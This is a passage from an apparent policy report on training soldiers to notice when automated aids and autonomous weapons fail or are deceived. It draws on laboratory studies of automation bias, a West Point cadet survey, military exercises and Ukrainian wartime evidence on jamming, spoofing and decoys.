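When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice, so the gap had almost disappeared. The first group had learned from one missed fault during the test roughly what the second had learned in training. This is more encouraging for a control room, where the aid's first miss may be harmless, than for an air-defence crew, where it may be an incoming missile.

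At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Training made no difference to whether they followed it. Students who had seen the aid miss faults were better at watching for silent failures, but no better at doubting its advice.

An earlier experiment at the same institute, which Bahner and colleagues describe, had the opposite design. After meeting wrong diagnoses, trainees checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned to distrust the function that had failed. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because there is no reason to doubt the parts of a system that work. They conclude that training has to include failures of every function.

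For a weapon, the list of failures to rehearse is long. If the navigation, detection, classification and data link of the small drone in the earlier example can each fail silently or produce false output, there are eight kinds of failure, not counting combinations.

The groups in the 2008 experiment had about a dozen people each, so a single student could shift a group's percentage by eight to ten points. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported a larger study that used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students, who first had to pass a test of their own fault-finding skills. Half of them met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them met one at the end. Among students who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before, 20% followed the final one, compared with 4.5% of those who had.

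This looks like a strong effect, but it comes from nine people in one group and two in the other. The early failure happened in the same session, between half an hour and two hours before the test, so it was closer to a recent bad experience on the job than to a course. The result does support the idea that experiencing wrong advice protects people against wrong advice later. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that failures affect users more strongly than good experiences do, but that work came from the same laboratory, so it is not fully independent support.

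When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of people followed it in the 2008 experiment and 20% in the 2010 one. The stricter entry test may explain some of this difference, because people who can diagnose a fault themselves can compare the aid's answer with their own. That would fit John Hawley's worry about Patriot operators who never learn to fight the air battle without the computer. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and neither was designed to test manual skill.

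### Looking without seeing

Most advice on automation bias is to check the machine's answer against another source. The Berlin experiments show that this check can fail even when people do it.

In the 2008 study, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already called up every reading they needed to reject it. Reichenbach and colleagues investigated this by stopping the simulation right after the last decision and asking students what they had seen. Of the eleven students who had followed the wrong advice, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have kept clicking through the displays out of habit without properly taking in the readings.

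An operator may learn to open the camera picture, the map and the radar in the right order without learning to check the target. An instructor assessing the crew will probably see the right order and conclude that the operator has checked it. The instructor would learn more by asking how the river on the camera picture related to the river on the map, and could ask this in training as well as in assessment.

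### Reduced, but not prevented

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It adds that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the poor monitoring of a machine that usually works.

The experiments only partly conflict with this conclusion, because none of the training they tested prevented automation bias entirely. Skitka's best-trained crews still followed more than two in five wrong instructions, and some of the Berlin students failed even after meeting the same kind of failure in training. But several kinds of training reduced the bias, by between a third and three quarters in the most favourable comparisons. A government should take the review's conclusion seriously before relying on trained operators as the only barrier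 against a deceived weapon, but it still has some reason to train them if it wants them to catch more mistakes than they do now.

Researchers also disagree on whether a long record of good performance makes people careless. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reichenbach and colleagues compared students who had received five correct diagnoses with students who had received 20, and found no significant difference in how many followed a later wrong one. Twenty diagnoses in two hours is a much shorter record than months of uneventful watches, so the review is probably the better guide to military service. If the review is right, armed forces will need to add more failures to training with the reliable aids they want to buy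 than to training with mediocre ones.

Another experiment, with 45 people and a similar process-control simulation, tested whether the effect of training lasts. Participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, and came back for a three-hour test a week later. Those whose aid had missed faults in training were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. This again suggests that people learn about the failure they have met. Such training may also give them false confidence, because they think they know the aid's weakness. Wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

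A week is short for armed forces, whose crews may deploy months after training. But even this result should worry an instructor, because much of the training's purpose was to change trust.

### Lost signals and false ones

The experimenters scheduled the failures in these studies, and the students had no reason to suspect sabotage. Some laboratory results are still relevant to interference. In another process-control experiment, participants got used to a perfect aid, which then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but the wrong answer reduced their accuracy much more.

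Losing the aid resembles jamming, and getting a wrong answer from it resembles spoofing. The experiment therefore suggests that a crew with a false position will do worse than a crew with none, even if both have the same alternative sources of information. It follows that practising with the navigation switched off, which is easy to arrange, is a poor substitute for practising with a false position.

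Taylor (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, observes that most work on false satellite signals deals with technical detection and defence and often neglects human factors. Taylor exposed student pilots to spoofing in a simulated Cessna 172 with a modern digital cockpit. Questionnaires measured their experience and their confidence in satellite navigation before the flight, and their workload afterwards.

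Taylor describes the study as a first step towards identifying how spoofing exploits human weaknesses. This has to come before a test of training, because an instructor needs to know whether pilots fail to notice that the position is false, notice the signs but dismiss them, or believe the signs but have no time to act. The findings may not apply to drones, because a pilot in a small aircraft can look out of the window and check a compass, while a drone operator may have only a narrow camera picture sent over a link the enemy is also attacking.

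A proper experiment on training would teach one of two groups of operators to compare the camera picture with the map, then shift the reported position of some drones without warning. It would also have to include flights without spoofing and count how many good missions each group abandoned, because otherwise operators could get the best score by declaring every position false.

### Cadets at West Point

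Most subjects so far have been students with no military training. Kahn and colleagues compared future American officers with civilians and describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The course director of a compulsory class on international relations emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny addition to their marks. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of the public in nine countries.

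Every participant had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In the five easier real rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer.

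After most rounds, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, who had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. One of the nine conditions had no recommendation.

| | West Point cadets, 2025 | Public, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
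| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Knowledge of and experience with AI (index from 0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Estimated chance of switching to a wrong AI recommendation in the easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

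The last row is the main result, estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues also report raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0%. These are about half as large, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The cadets made only 20 such errors.

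Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was well tested, and it made little difference whether the source was a person or a machine. The public's answers barely depended on either. When asked about their attitudes, cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about what AI could do and more worried about its dangers. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed were ahead by 26.6 points. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated.

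### Did the cadets ignore good advice?

Kahn and colleagues found no such difference in how often people rejected good advice (algorithm aversion), which happened in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They had expected cadets to do better, and infer that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice does not make them more willing to follow good advice.

The 44% figure may overstate how often cadets rejected good advice, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted the cadet in about half of them. The analysis includes 516 rounds, close to the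 full 524. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed may therefore have been counted as rejecting good advice.

If so, the figure could never have been much higher than 50% for anyone, and the near tie between the two groups means little. Kahn and colleagues warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. The study is good evidence that cadets followed bad advice less often, but it leaves open whether they also rejected useful advice.

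### Why the survey cannot credit training

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on warfighting, decision-making and AI makes appropriate use of algorithms more likely, but accept that they can't prove it. They are right to be cautious, because cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selected them from people who wanted a military career, so they may have been careful decision-makers before their first lesson.

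The groups also differed in how well they could do the task. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Many of them had evidently not learned to tell the aircraft apart, or weren't trying very hard. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following any advice, and someone who clicks through a survey without reading it will ignore the description of the advice's source. The model includes the practice score, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets' advantage might therefore reflect attention or aircraft recognition more than any understanding of AI.

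The results don't fit the AI-training explanation particularly well either. If learning about AI protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often, but AI background had no significant effect in the model.

The surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this is harmless because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and because most people's understanding of AI had not changed much. The first reason is fair, but the second is less convincing because by 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes, which may have taught them caution without academy training. The public sample also came from nine countries and the cadets from one, and more than half the cadets who received the email did not finish the survey.

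A better test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could survey cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate, or give half a class an extra course on AI failures and compare the two halves. Cadets with the same background and motivation would then differ mainly in their training.

The cadets trusted a well-tested system more than an untested one, which looks like their best result. That is sensible, and West Point wants to teach it. But in the experiment, the description of a system's testing did not predict whether its recommendations were right. The same can happen in war, when an enemy deceives a thoroughly tested sensor. Cadets who rely on the test record could then be easier to mislead than people who ignore it, unless they have also learned what the tests left out.

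### A little knowledge and a lot of trust

The public sample used here is part of a larger nine-country survey, in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn questioned 9,000 adults in 2022 in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and in the cities of China and Russia. According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias in the full survey followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants in the full sample were also more likely to change their answer when the source was well tested, but the young, educated participants among them were not.

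If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI might increase over-reliance before a longer course reduces it. That would be a problem for the "AI for National Security Curriculum" that the White House ordered in June 2026, which is supposed to reach many people and may not go very deep. But the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course, so it can't show that teaching moves a person along the curve. It also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

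The 2026 study found no effect of AI background, which seems to contradict the earlier survey, but the two results can be reconciled. The study tested for a steady rise or fall in errors as AI background increased, and such a test can miss a curve that rises and then falls. Its sample was also younger, better educated and much smaller than the survey's.

Paul Lushenko has studied attitudes to AI in the American armed forces. In 2024 he and Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets about AI in future wars, and in 2025 he published a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented cases whose details the researcher varies. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it.

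This is consistent with the West Point cadets' mix of enthusiasm and worry. It also shows why attitudes are weak evidence of how people will behave. Skitka's students had a low opinion of their aid's reliability but still made errors by following it, and some of the Berlin students checked everything without noticing that anything was wrong. An officer who supports strict oversight of AI on a questionnaire may still accept a wrong target late at night.

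### Time, stress and a reacting enemy

These experiments leave out most of what makes war difficult for a crew. The longest delay between training and test was a week, in the study of 45 people, and the other training experiments tested people on the same day. They can show that a lesson works while it is fresh, which is useful for a briefing before a mission, but they provide little evidence about whether a course still helps months later.

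Time pressure is the closest these experiments come to combat stress. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, and the students in Skitka's and the Berlin experiments had to do several tasks at once. Researchers have also studied how sleep deprivation, one hardship of military life, affects automation bias. None of these conditions resembles believing that a missile will arrive within a minute, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. Fear might make people stick to the machine's answer or, as on the Vincennes, to their own.

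The training experiments also had no opponent choosing when the aid failed, so their results are probably too favourable to training. The Berlin students who had practised with faults the aid missed did well because the test contained faults of that kind. An enemy who knew what they had practised would have made the aid give wrong diagnoses instead. To test whether training holds up against someone looking for its gaps, experimenters could ask another participant to play the enemy, with a few ways to corrupt the aid and a reward for every mistake the crew makes.

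The aids have changed too. Skitka's aid announced gauge readings and the Berlin aid chose from a short list of faults, so students could learn exactly how to check them. Kahn and colleagues point out that the errors of current AI often look plausible. They also cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to think critically and verify the answer independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation of a classifier's decision may therefore help a crew that can test it against the camera picture but mislead one that cannot.

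Kahn and colleagues suggest future experiments with teams to study what happens when standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. In that case, an operator who accepts a wrong target is doing what the organisation asked. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, because the Army had taught them to trust the software.

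## Exercises and simulations against an opposing force

A military exercise can put a whole unit, working under its own procedures, against an opponent who chooses when and how to interfere. The laboratory experiments had neither a whole unit nor such an opponent. Whether the unit learns the limits of its weapons depends on how the organisers run the exercise, and especially on what they do afterwards.

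### How an exercise can teach limits

Suppose a crew flies the small drone from the earlier example over a training area to find launchers that an opposing force is hiding. If the organisers tell that force where to park and when to start jamming, the crew will face only the problems the organisers thought of. An opposing force that is free to react may notice after two flights that the drone always arrives from the south, and move its decoys there.

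The opposing force should interfere without warning. A crew who know their navigation will fail at ten o'clock can practise responding to the failure, but not noticing it. Some flights should have no interference, so that crews don't learn to doubt everything.

After an exercise, the organisers need to know what the drone did and what the crew believed at the time. If they fed the drone a false position, its log will contain that position, so they need a separate tracker to record where it actually went. People who have heard how a mission ended tend to remember having suspected it all along, so an observer should ask the crew what they believe during the flight and write down the answers. The crew can then compare those answers with the tracker's record.

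| Minute | What the crew believed | What happened | What to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The drone is inside its search area | It was 400 metres outside, with a false position | Which landmark on the camera picture gave this away |
| 18 | The enemy has jammed the data link | A cable had come loose | How to tell a fault from an attack |
| 19 | Without a link, the drone will fly home | It went on searching, as the commander had set it to do | Why the commander chose that setting, and why the crew did not know |
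| 24 | The drone has reported a decoy | It had reported a real launcher | Why the crew rejected a correct alert |

If the drone then found and destroyed another launcher, the unit would have completed its mission. Without the comparison, nobody would know that the crew had been wrong about their drone four times in 15 minutes.

Unlike an exercise against an opposing force, a scripted demonstration is meant to show that equipment works, so the organisers choose conditions in which it does. That may be reasonable when they want to impress a buyer or an ally, but soldiers who take part can leave more confident in the equipment without having learned more about it. In the Berlin experiments, trainees whose aid had worked perfectly were the most likely to miss its first failure.

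Free play also makes crews hard to compare, because an opponent who can do anything will set each crew a different problem. A better score may only mean that the crew faced an easier one. To compare crews fairly, organisers have to repeat the same interference, which makes the exercise more scripted. They probably need free play to find new failures and repeated scenarios to see whether crews have learned to handle them.

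### Thirteen soldiers in a simulation

Military Times reported that 13 soldiers in an Army Research Laboratory study of 30 September 2026 spent two weeks in a simulation, running a formation of crewed and robotic vehicles against a human-controlled opposing force under "contested conditions". They had one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Army's programme to replace its helicopters, and a shared supply of "launched effects", small drones released from a larger vehicle or aircraft.

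The researchers found that the formation adapted rapidly and the soldiers developed effective ways to coordinate. The soldiers' perceived workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. Military Times mentions no test of whether the soldiers understood what their robots were doing or could tell when one had gone wrong.

Workload is a poor substitute for testing whether a crew notices interference, because a crew that has not noticed a false position has no extra work to do. A stable workload under interference could mean that the crew handled the problem well or that they never noticed it.

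People's self-reports can also differ from their performance. EIN Presswire's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system*, an Army release, describes an experiment in which soldiers in a simulator tried eight controllers for remotely driven vehicles. Some preferred one type but performed better with another, and the psychologist in charge concluded that surveys were not enough.

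Real robots may be harder for a crew to control than simulated ones. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that during field testing in 2024, one unit decided it needed three control vehicles for every two robots, although the Army had expected two to be enough. Those robots were early versions, so this doesn't refute the simulation, but it is a reason to repeat the work outdoors with real robots.

Researchers can also measure how people's behaviour in a simulator differs from their behaviour in the real setting. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) used real buildings patrolled by security robots and a virtual copy of them. The copy matched the floor plans, the robots' speed and routes, and each participant's walking speed, so any remaining difference in behaviour would probably come from the simulation itself. The same method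 would suit a drone crew under simulated jamming.

The laboratory's feasibility study supports only the conclusion that one group of soldiers could run such a formation in a simulator without feeling overwhelmed. Another study from the same laboratory listed communications, shared understanding, mental workload and soldiers' trust in robots as subjects that need more research.

### Jamming without a jammer

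Organisers often simulate interference because real interference is hard to arrange. A jammer that blocks a unit's receivers can also cut off nearby mobile phones, and jamming satellite navigation can affect aircraft far outside the training area. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore warns pilots before military tests that may disrupt GPS. In an Army account, *Emulating the invisible threat*, Feeney (2026) writes that training with real jamming often requires extensive coordination with local and federal agencies to protect civilian infrastructure. Having to arrange jamming in advance also limits the opposing force's freedom to react.

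Remote ranges allow more interference. Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona can control a large part of the radio spectrum, according to *1st Armored Division support vital to Concept Focused Warfighting Experiment* (Schauer, 2026). White Sands in New Mexico can simulate advanced threats in the open air, according to the U.S. Army's *ADS-CFT advances Technical, Operational experimentation*. According to the same account, experiments can include degraded communications at the National Training Center in California and the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where whole brigades fight a resident opposing force. But few units can use these sites often, and crews who arrive at a range known for jamming will expect to be jammed.

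The Army tried another method at Ivy Mass, an exercise that the 4th Infantry Division held in Colorado in April and May 2026. Engineers connected small devices to the communications systems of important vehicles to imitate the effects of jamming on satellite and mobile-phone links. The devices transmitted nothing, so they could not disturb anyone else. When a link failed, soldiers had to work out whether the cause was a broken cable, a hardware fault or an enemy attack, and then switch to a backup. The engineers also wanted soldiers to understand that destroying the nearest jammer does not end the jamming, because more distant ones will continue at a lower intensity.

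Feeney says the division's reports about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. This is good evidence that soldiers met far more interference than usual and reported it to their superiors, but not that they diagnosed it correctly. The engineers controlled the devices, so they could in principle have checked each report against what they were doing at the time and counted the missed attacks and false alarms, but Feeney gives no such count.

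The Ivy Mass exercise tested communications rather than autonomous weapons, and its devices imitated only the loss of a signal. A false signal is probably more dangerous than a lost one. It is probably also harder to practise with outdoors, because a real drone given a false position may leave the range. Organisers could instead show the crew a false position while a safety officer watches the true one, or use a simulator.

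Simulation can also provide an enemy larger than any training area could hold. At the Army's recent Project Convergence Capstone 6 experiment, a modelling team worked with the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at the National Training Center. The team produced threats that would otherwise be "impossible to replicate at scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. This lets a headquarters practise command against a realistic enemy, but the simulated enemy can use only the deceptions programmed into the software.

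### Project Flytrap and the "new basics"

Project Flytrap is a series of exercises in which American and allied troops learn to fight small drones. The earlier rounds, in Germany and Poland, focused on small units and individual operators. The fifth round, held at Pabradė in Lithuania in May 2026, brought together a squadron of the US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment, an American air-defence brigade and British paratroopers. They tested more than 50 products, including radars, jammers, interceptors and ground robots, against what the Department of War's *Defeating the Swarm* (2026) calls a live opposing force. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) In one phase, described in EIN Presswire's *Counter-drone crucible* (2026), the American infantry fought the British paratroopers.

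Flytrap therefore had an opponent that was free to choose its own actions, and at least part of the record needed for a useful review. MeriTalk's *Army, Allies Test 20 Counter-Drone System in Flytrap Exercise* reports that an Army team collected instrument data and that organisers applied the test standards of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force for the first time. The data measured how the systems performed, but no public account describes anyone comparing the data with what the operators had believed.

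That would have been worth doing, because the equipment was new to its users. "This technology is brand new," said Sergeant Connor Henrickson, an infantryman quoted in EIN Presswire's *FlyTrap 5.0*, and he said he felt ready to use it. He may well have been right, but a good opponent should test whether soldiers who feel ready at the start of an exercise really are.

Major Jared Whitaker, who led the technical assessment, said that at Flytrap "in some ways failure is still success", because manufacturers could fix the faults soldiers had found. This is a far healthier attitude than the one behind a scripted demonstration. But if soldiers report a fault only to the manufacturer, the next crew may receive the equipment before it is repaired and not know about the fault. General Christopher Donahue, who commands the US Army in Europe and Africa, promised to share the lessons across the American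 forces and with allies. To teach the equipment's limits, those lessons would have to include faults that have not been fixed.

Stassis (2026), in *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*, reported that leaders of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment said in October 2026 that soldiers need "new basics". A fuller summary by The Vanguard USA lists flying small drones, countering enemy drones, using ground robots and hiding electromagnetic signatures, the radio emissions an enemy can use to find a unit. The old basics included marksmanship, map reading and reacting to drones and jamming. Command Sergeant Major Jesse Clark wants everyone, in the rear as well as at the front, to learn the new basics, and suggested expert badges to help soldiers retain the skills.

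The listed skills do not include recognising that your own drone has been deceived, although an instructor could teach that as part of flying one. The badges could help, since Directive 3000.09 sets no pass mark, but officials have not said what a soldier would have to do to earn a badge. A badge for launching quickly and without mistakes would reward the kind of drill that left Patriot crews unprepared for surprises.

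The regiment's commander, Colonel Timothy Price, has described using cheap drones and decoy robots to fool enemy sensors during an attack. Two troops might learn more by practising this in turn, one setting decoys and the other searching, and then showing each other what they had done.

### Target recognition and African Lion

Aided target recognition is software that picks out possible targets in camera images. The Army has tried such a tool with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to adapt it for drone missions, according to ExecutiveGov. Its developers train the software on images from many environments to find hidden or camouflaged targets. They plan a live flight test at Yuma and are combining the tool with software that lets groups of drones work together.

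ExecutiveGov reports what the engineers learned from the soldiers, but not whether the soldiers learned when to distrust the tool. They may have learned a good deal, since Wood thinks testing a system is one way operators become familiar with it. An exercise could test this by mixing decoys with real vehicles and recording which alerts the soldiers accept. This is more urgent because the tool is meant to be used across groups of drones, and one good decoy might fool them all.

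African Lion 2026, a large US-led exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations, looked more like a demonstration, at least in the parts reporters saw. More than a dozen contractors showed their products, including an armed ground robot that drove itself to a chosen point while a person controlled the gun. Far away in Agadir, staff chose targets using Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing battlefield data. An officer told CBS News (*AI warfare is here*, 2026) that one decision had taken three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. A person still approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire.

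CBS News describes no jamming, false data or decoys in the drill. The three-minute decision therefore shows that the staff can act quickly, but not that they can decide correctly at that speed when someone is deceiving them. A harder drill would plant a false report in the data and test whether anyone in Agadir stopped the strike. If the staff needed 20 minutes to find the false report, commanders would learn more about how quickly they can safely decide.

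### Opponents with experience

The U.S. Army's training area at Hohenfels in Germany has used robots against visiting units for several years. In a 2022 exercise there, 5,600 American and allied soldiers met or worked with robotic vehicles. The Army's *US Army tests ground robotics in multinational exercise* reports that the visitors learned enemy robots could weaken them before they met a human opponent. Breaking Defense's *Army’s robotic vehicle slipped behind ‘enemy’ lines in European exercise* describes smoke covering an airfield as attack helicopters scrambled to meet an air assault. Such surprises teach people what an enemy's machines can do, but only part of what they need to know about their own.

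In the first half of 2026, American troops faced opponents with much more recent experience at Combined Resolve, another exercise in Germany. Ukrainian drone units easily found and "destroyed" soldiers and armoured vehicles from Fort Hood, Texas, according to a Wall Street Journal story retold in Lrytas' *Karinėse pratybose su ukrainiečiais* (2026). A second Lithuanian account, 15min's *WSJ*, says in its headline that the Ukrainians destroyed a whole American brigade.

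This is the most striking exercise result made public, but it is weak evidence of how well anyone understood autonomy. The brigade may have lost because it hid badly, lacked defences against drones, misread its equipment or faced unusually skilled pilots. Each cause calls for different training, and a list of destroyed vehicles doesn't show which ones applied. A very strong opponent can also end an exercise before the losing side has learned much, so organisers may have to "revive" the unit and let it try again.

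Dave Rowland, a retired Army colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, want brigades to train with large numbers of autonomous systems at their own bases and discover failures there before they go to a combat training centre. One argument for this is that an expert opposing force is expensive, and a unit wastes the chance to train against it if it is only then learning what its drones do without a link.

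### Are commanders trained too?

Most of the detailed accounts concern operators and junior leaders. Captain Brendan Printup, who commanded a troop at Flytrap, said of sergeants and more junior soldiers in the counter-drone battle, "this is their fight." At Ivy Mass, an engineer explained to vehicle commanders what the devices were doing to their communications, which is similar to the review described above. But a vehicle commander leads one crew and has a role closer to an operator's than to that of the officer who decides where a weapon may search and for how long.

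Brigade commanders and their staffs train at the combat training centres, a headquarters ran the targeting at African Lion, and the next round of Flytrap will involve a whole brigade. Commanders also need to make the decisions that could go wrong under interference, such as where the drone searches and what it does when it loses its link. If the organisers have already made these choices, the commander can learn nothing about them.

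Organisers could ask commanders to write down, before launch, where they expect the weapon to go, what it will do if the enemy cuts the link and what would make them cancel the attack. Organisers could then compare these answers with the record of the exercise in front of the crew. Commanders may find this harder to accept than an exercise that exposes a manufacturer's failures, particularly if the superiors who will soon decide on their promotion are watching.

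### Fear, secrecy and small numbers

An exercise can make people tired, hurried and embarrassed, but it can't make them fear for their lives as the crew who shot down the Tornado did. Soldiers who calmly check a second source during an exercise in Lithuania might not do so under that fear, and organisers can't ethically test whether they would.

The opposing force can only guess at a real enemy's methods. Ukrainian opponents guess better than most because they have learned from combat, but they still use Ukrainian methods rather than Russian ones. Armed forces also have reason to keep their best information about a weapon's weaknesses out of a large exercise. Pabradė is about 30 kilometres from Belarus, an ally of Russia, and anyone listening from across the border might be interested in a method that reliably defeats an American drone.

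Small numbers make it hard to tell learning from luck. In an exercise with four deceptions, a crew that notices half of all deceptions on average has a 31% chance of noticing at least three, which would look like the result of good training. A crew that notices 80% on average has an 18% chance of noticing two or fewer. Team members also influence one another, so 13 soldiers in one formation provide much less evidence than 13 separate crews.

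Using more deceptions would help, but scores could still rise because of practice, better equipment or a tired opponent. To isolate the effect of a review, a division would need a comparison group. It could randomly assign ten of 20 crews to review each flight by comparing what they believed with the record, while the other ten hold an ordinary discussion. A few months later, it could test all 20 against an opposing force that uses a deception none of them has seen.

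## Wartime use: what jamming and deception have taught

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of weapons and crews against jamming and deception. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, each side has had years to study the other's drones, guided shells and radars and use what it learns. But hardly anyone at the front records what a crew believed before a weapon failed. The war therefore provides much clearer evidence of how interference affected weapons than of how training helped the people using them.

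### Missing drones and stray shells

The best-known early figures on drone losses in Ukraine come from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Its report *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling, Danylyuk and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022. Quadcopters survived about three flights on average and fixed-wing drones about six. Electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, was a major cause, though guns and missiles also destroyed many drones. A later RUSI report, *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, May 2023), put Ukraine's losses at roughly 10,000 drones a month.

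These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and many are meant to crash into their targets, so a count of lost drones no longer separates failures from successes. The share that reach a target is more useful. In February 2025 Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. This is one of the few published hints that skill matters, but skilled pilots may also have better drones or face weaker jammers.

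Satellite-guided shells are the clearest case of accuracy falling under interference. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that confidential Ukrainian assessments also put the hit rate below 10%, and that Ukraine had stopped using the shell. Both accounts describe the versions Ukraine had at the time, so they are a poor guide to how a newer version would perform.

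Suppose a commander plans to destroy a gun with three shells. If each has a 70% chance of hitting, and the misses are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will hit. If jamming cuts each shell's chance to 6%, that falls to 17%. The real chance is probably lower, since one jammer can affect all three shells.

The gun crew would see nothing unusual, because the shell leaves the barrel as usual. Someone has to watch where it lands, perhaps with a drone, and tell the crew and the commander. One miss proves little, because a shell with a 70% hit rate misses three times in ten. Three misses in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the crew would have good reason to stop and ask other batteries what they are seeing. A crew trained only to load and fire could waste shells for weeks while following its drill correctly.

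### Decoys that drew fire

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, the American rocket launcher, and that Russia had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. The number came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in making the decoys look successful, but it is more believable because Russia was also claiming to have destroyed more of these launchers than the United States had sent.

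Russian reconnaissance drones found the wooden copies of launchers and passed on their positions, and ships then fired missiles at them. The missiles may have worked perfectly. The error came earlier, when somebody looking at a drone's picture mistook a wooden copy for a real launcher. The training paragraph of Directive 3000.09 would not cover an American crew flying an unarmed drone in the same role.

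Russia has since used decoys on a larger scale. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending at Ukraine. They look enough like armed drones to draw the attention of air-defence crews, who often fire at them. The proportion has probably changed since, but the number of targets remained high a year later. In October 2025 alone, CSIS counted about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile.

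How much a crew should worry about decoys depends on how many interceptors it has. Suppose 100 drones approach, half of them decoys, and the crew has 60 interceptors that always hit. If it can't tell the drones apart, it will on average destroy 30 armed ones, and 20 will get through. If it learns to recognise 25 of the decoys and ignores them, only ten armed drones will get through on average. The crew would still be better off than at the start if it also wrongly ignored some armed drones, as long as there were fewer than 20. With 100 interceptors, however, it could shoot at everything, so any armed drone it wrongly ignored would be one it could have destroyed. A rule for ignoring suspected decoys that makes sense when interceptors are scarce can therefore get people killed once the crew is resupplied.

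### Moving the controls on board

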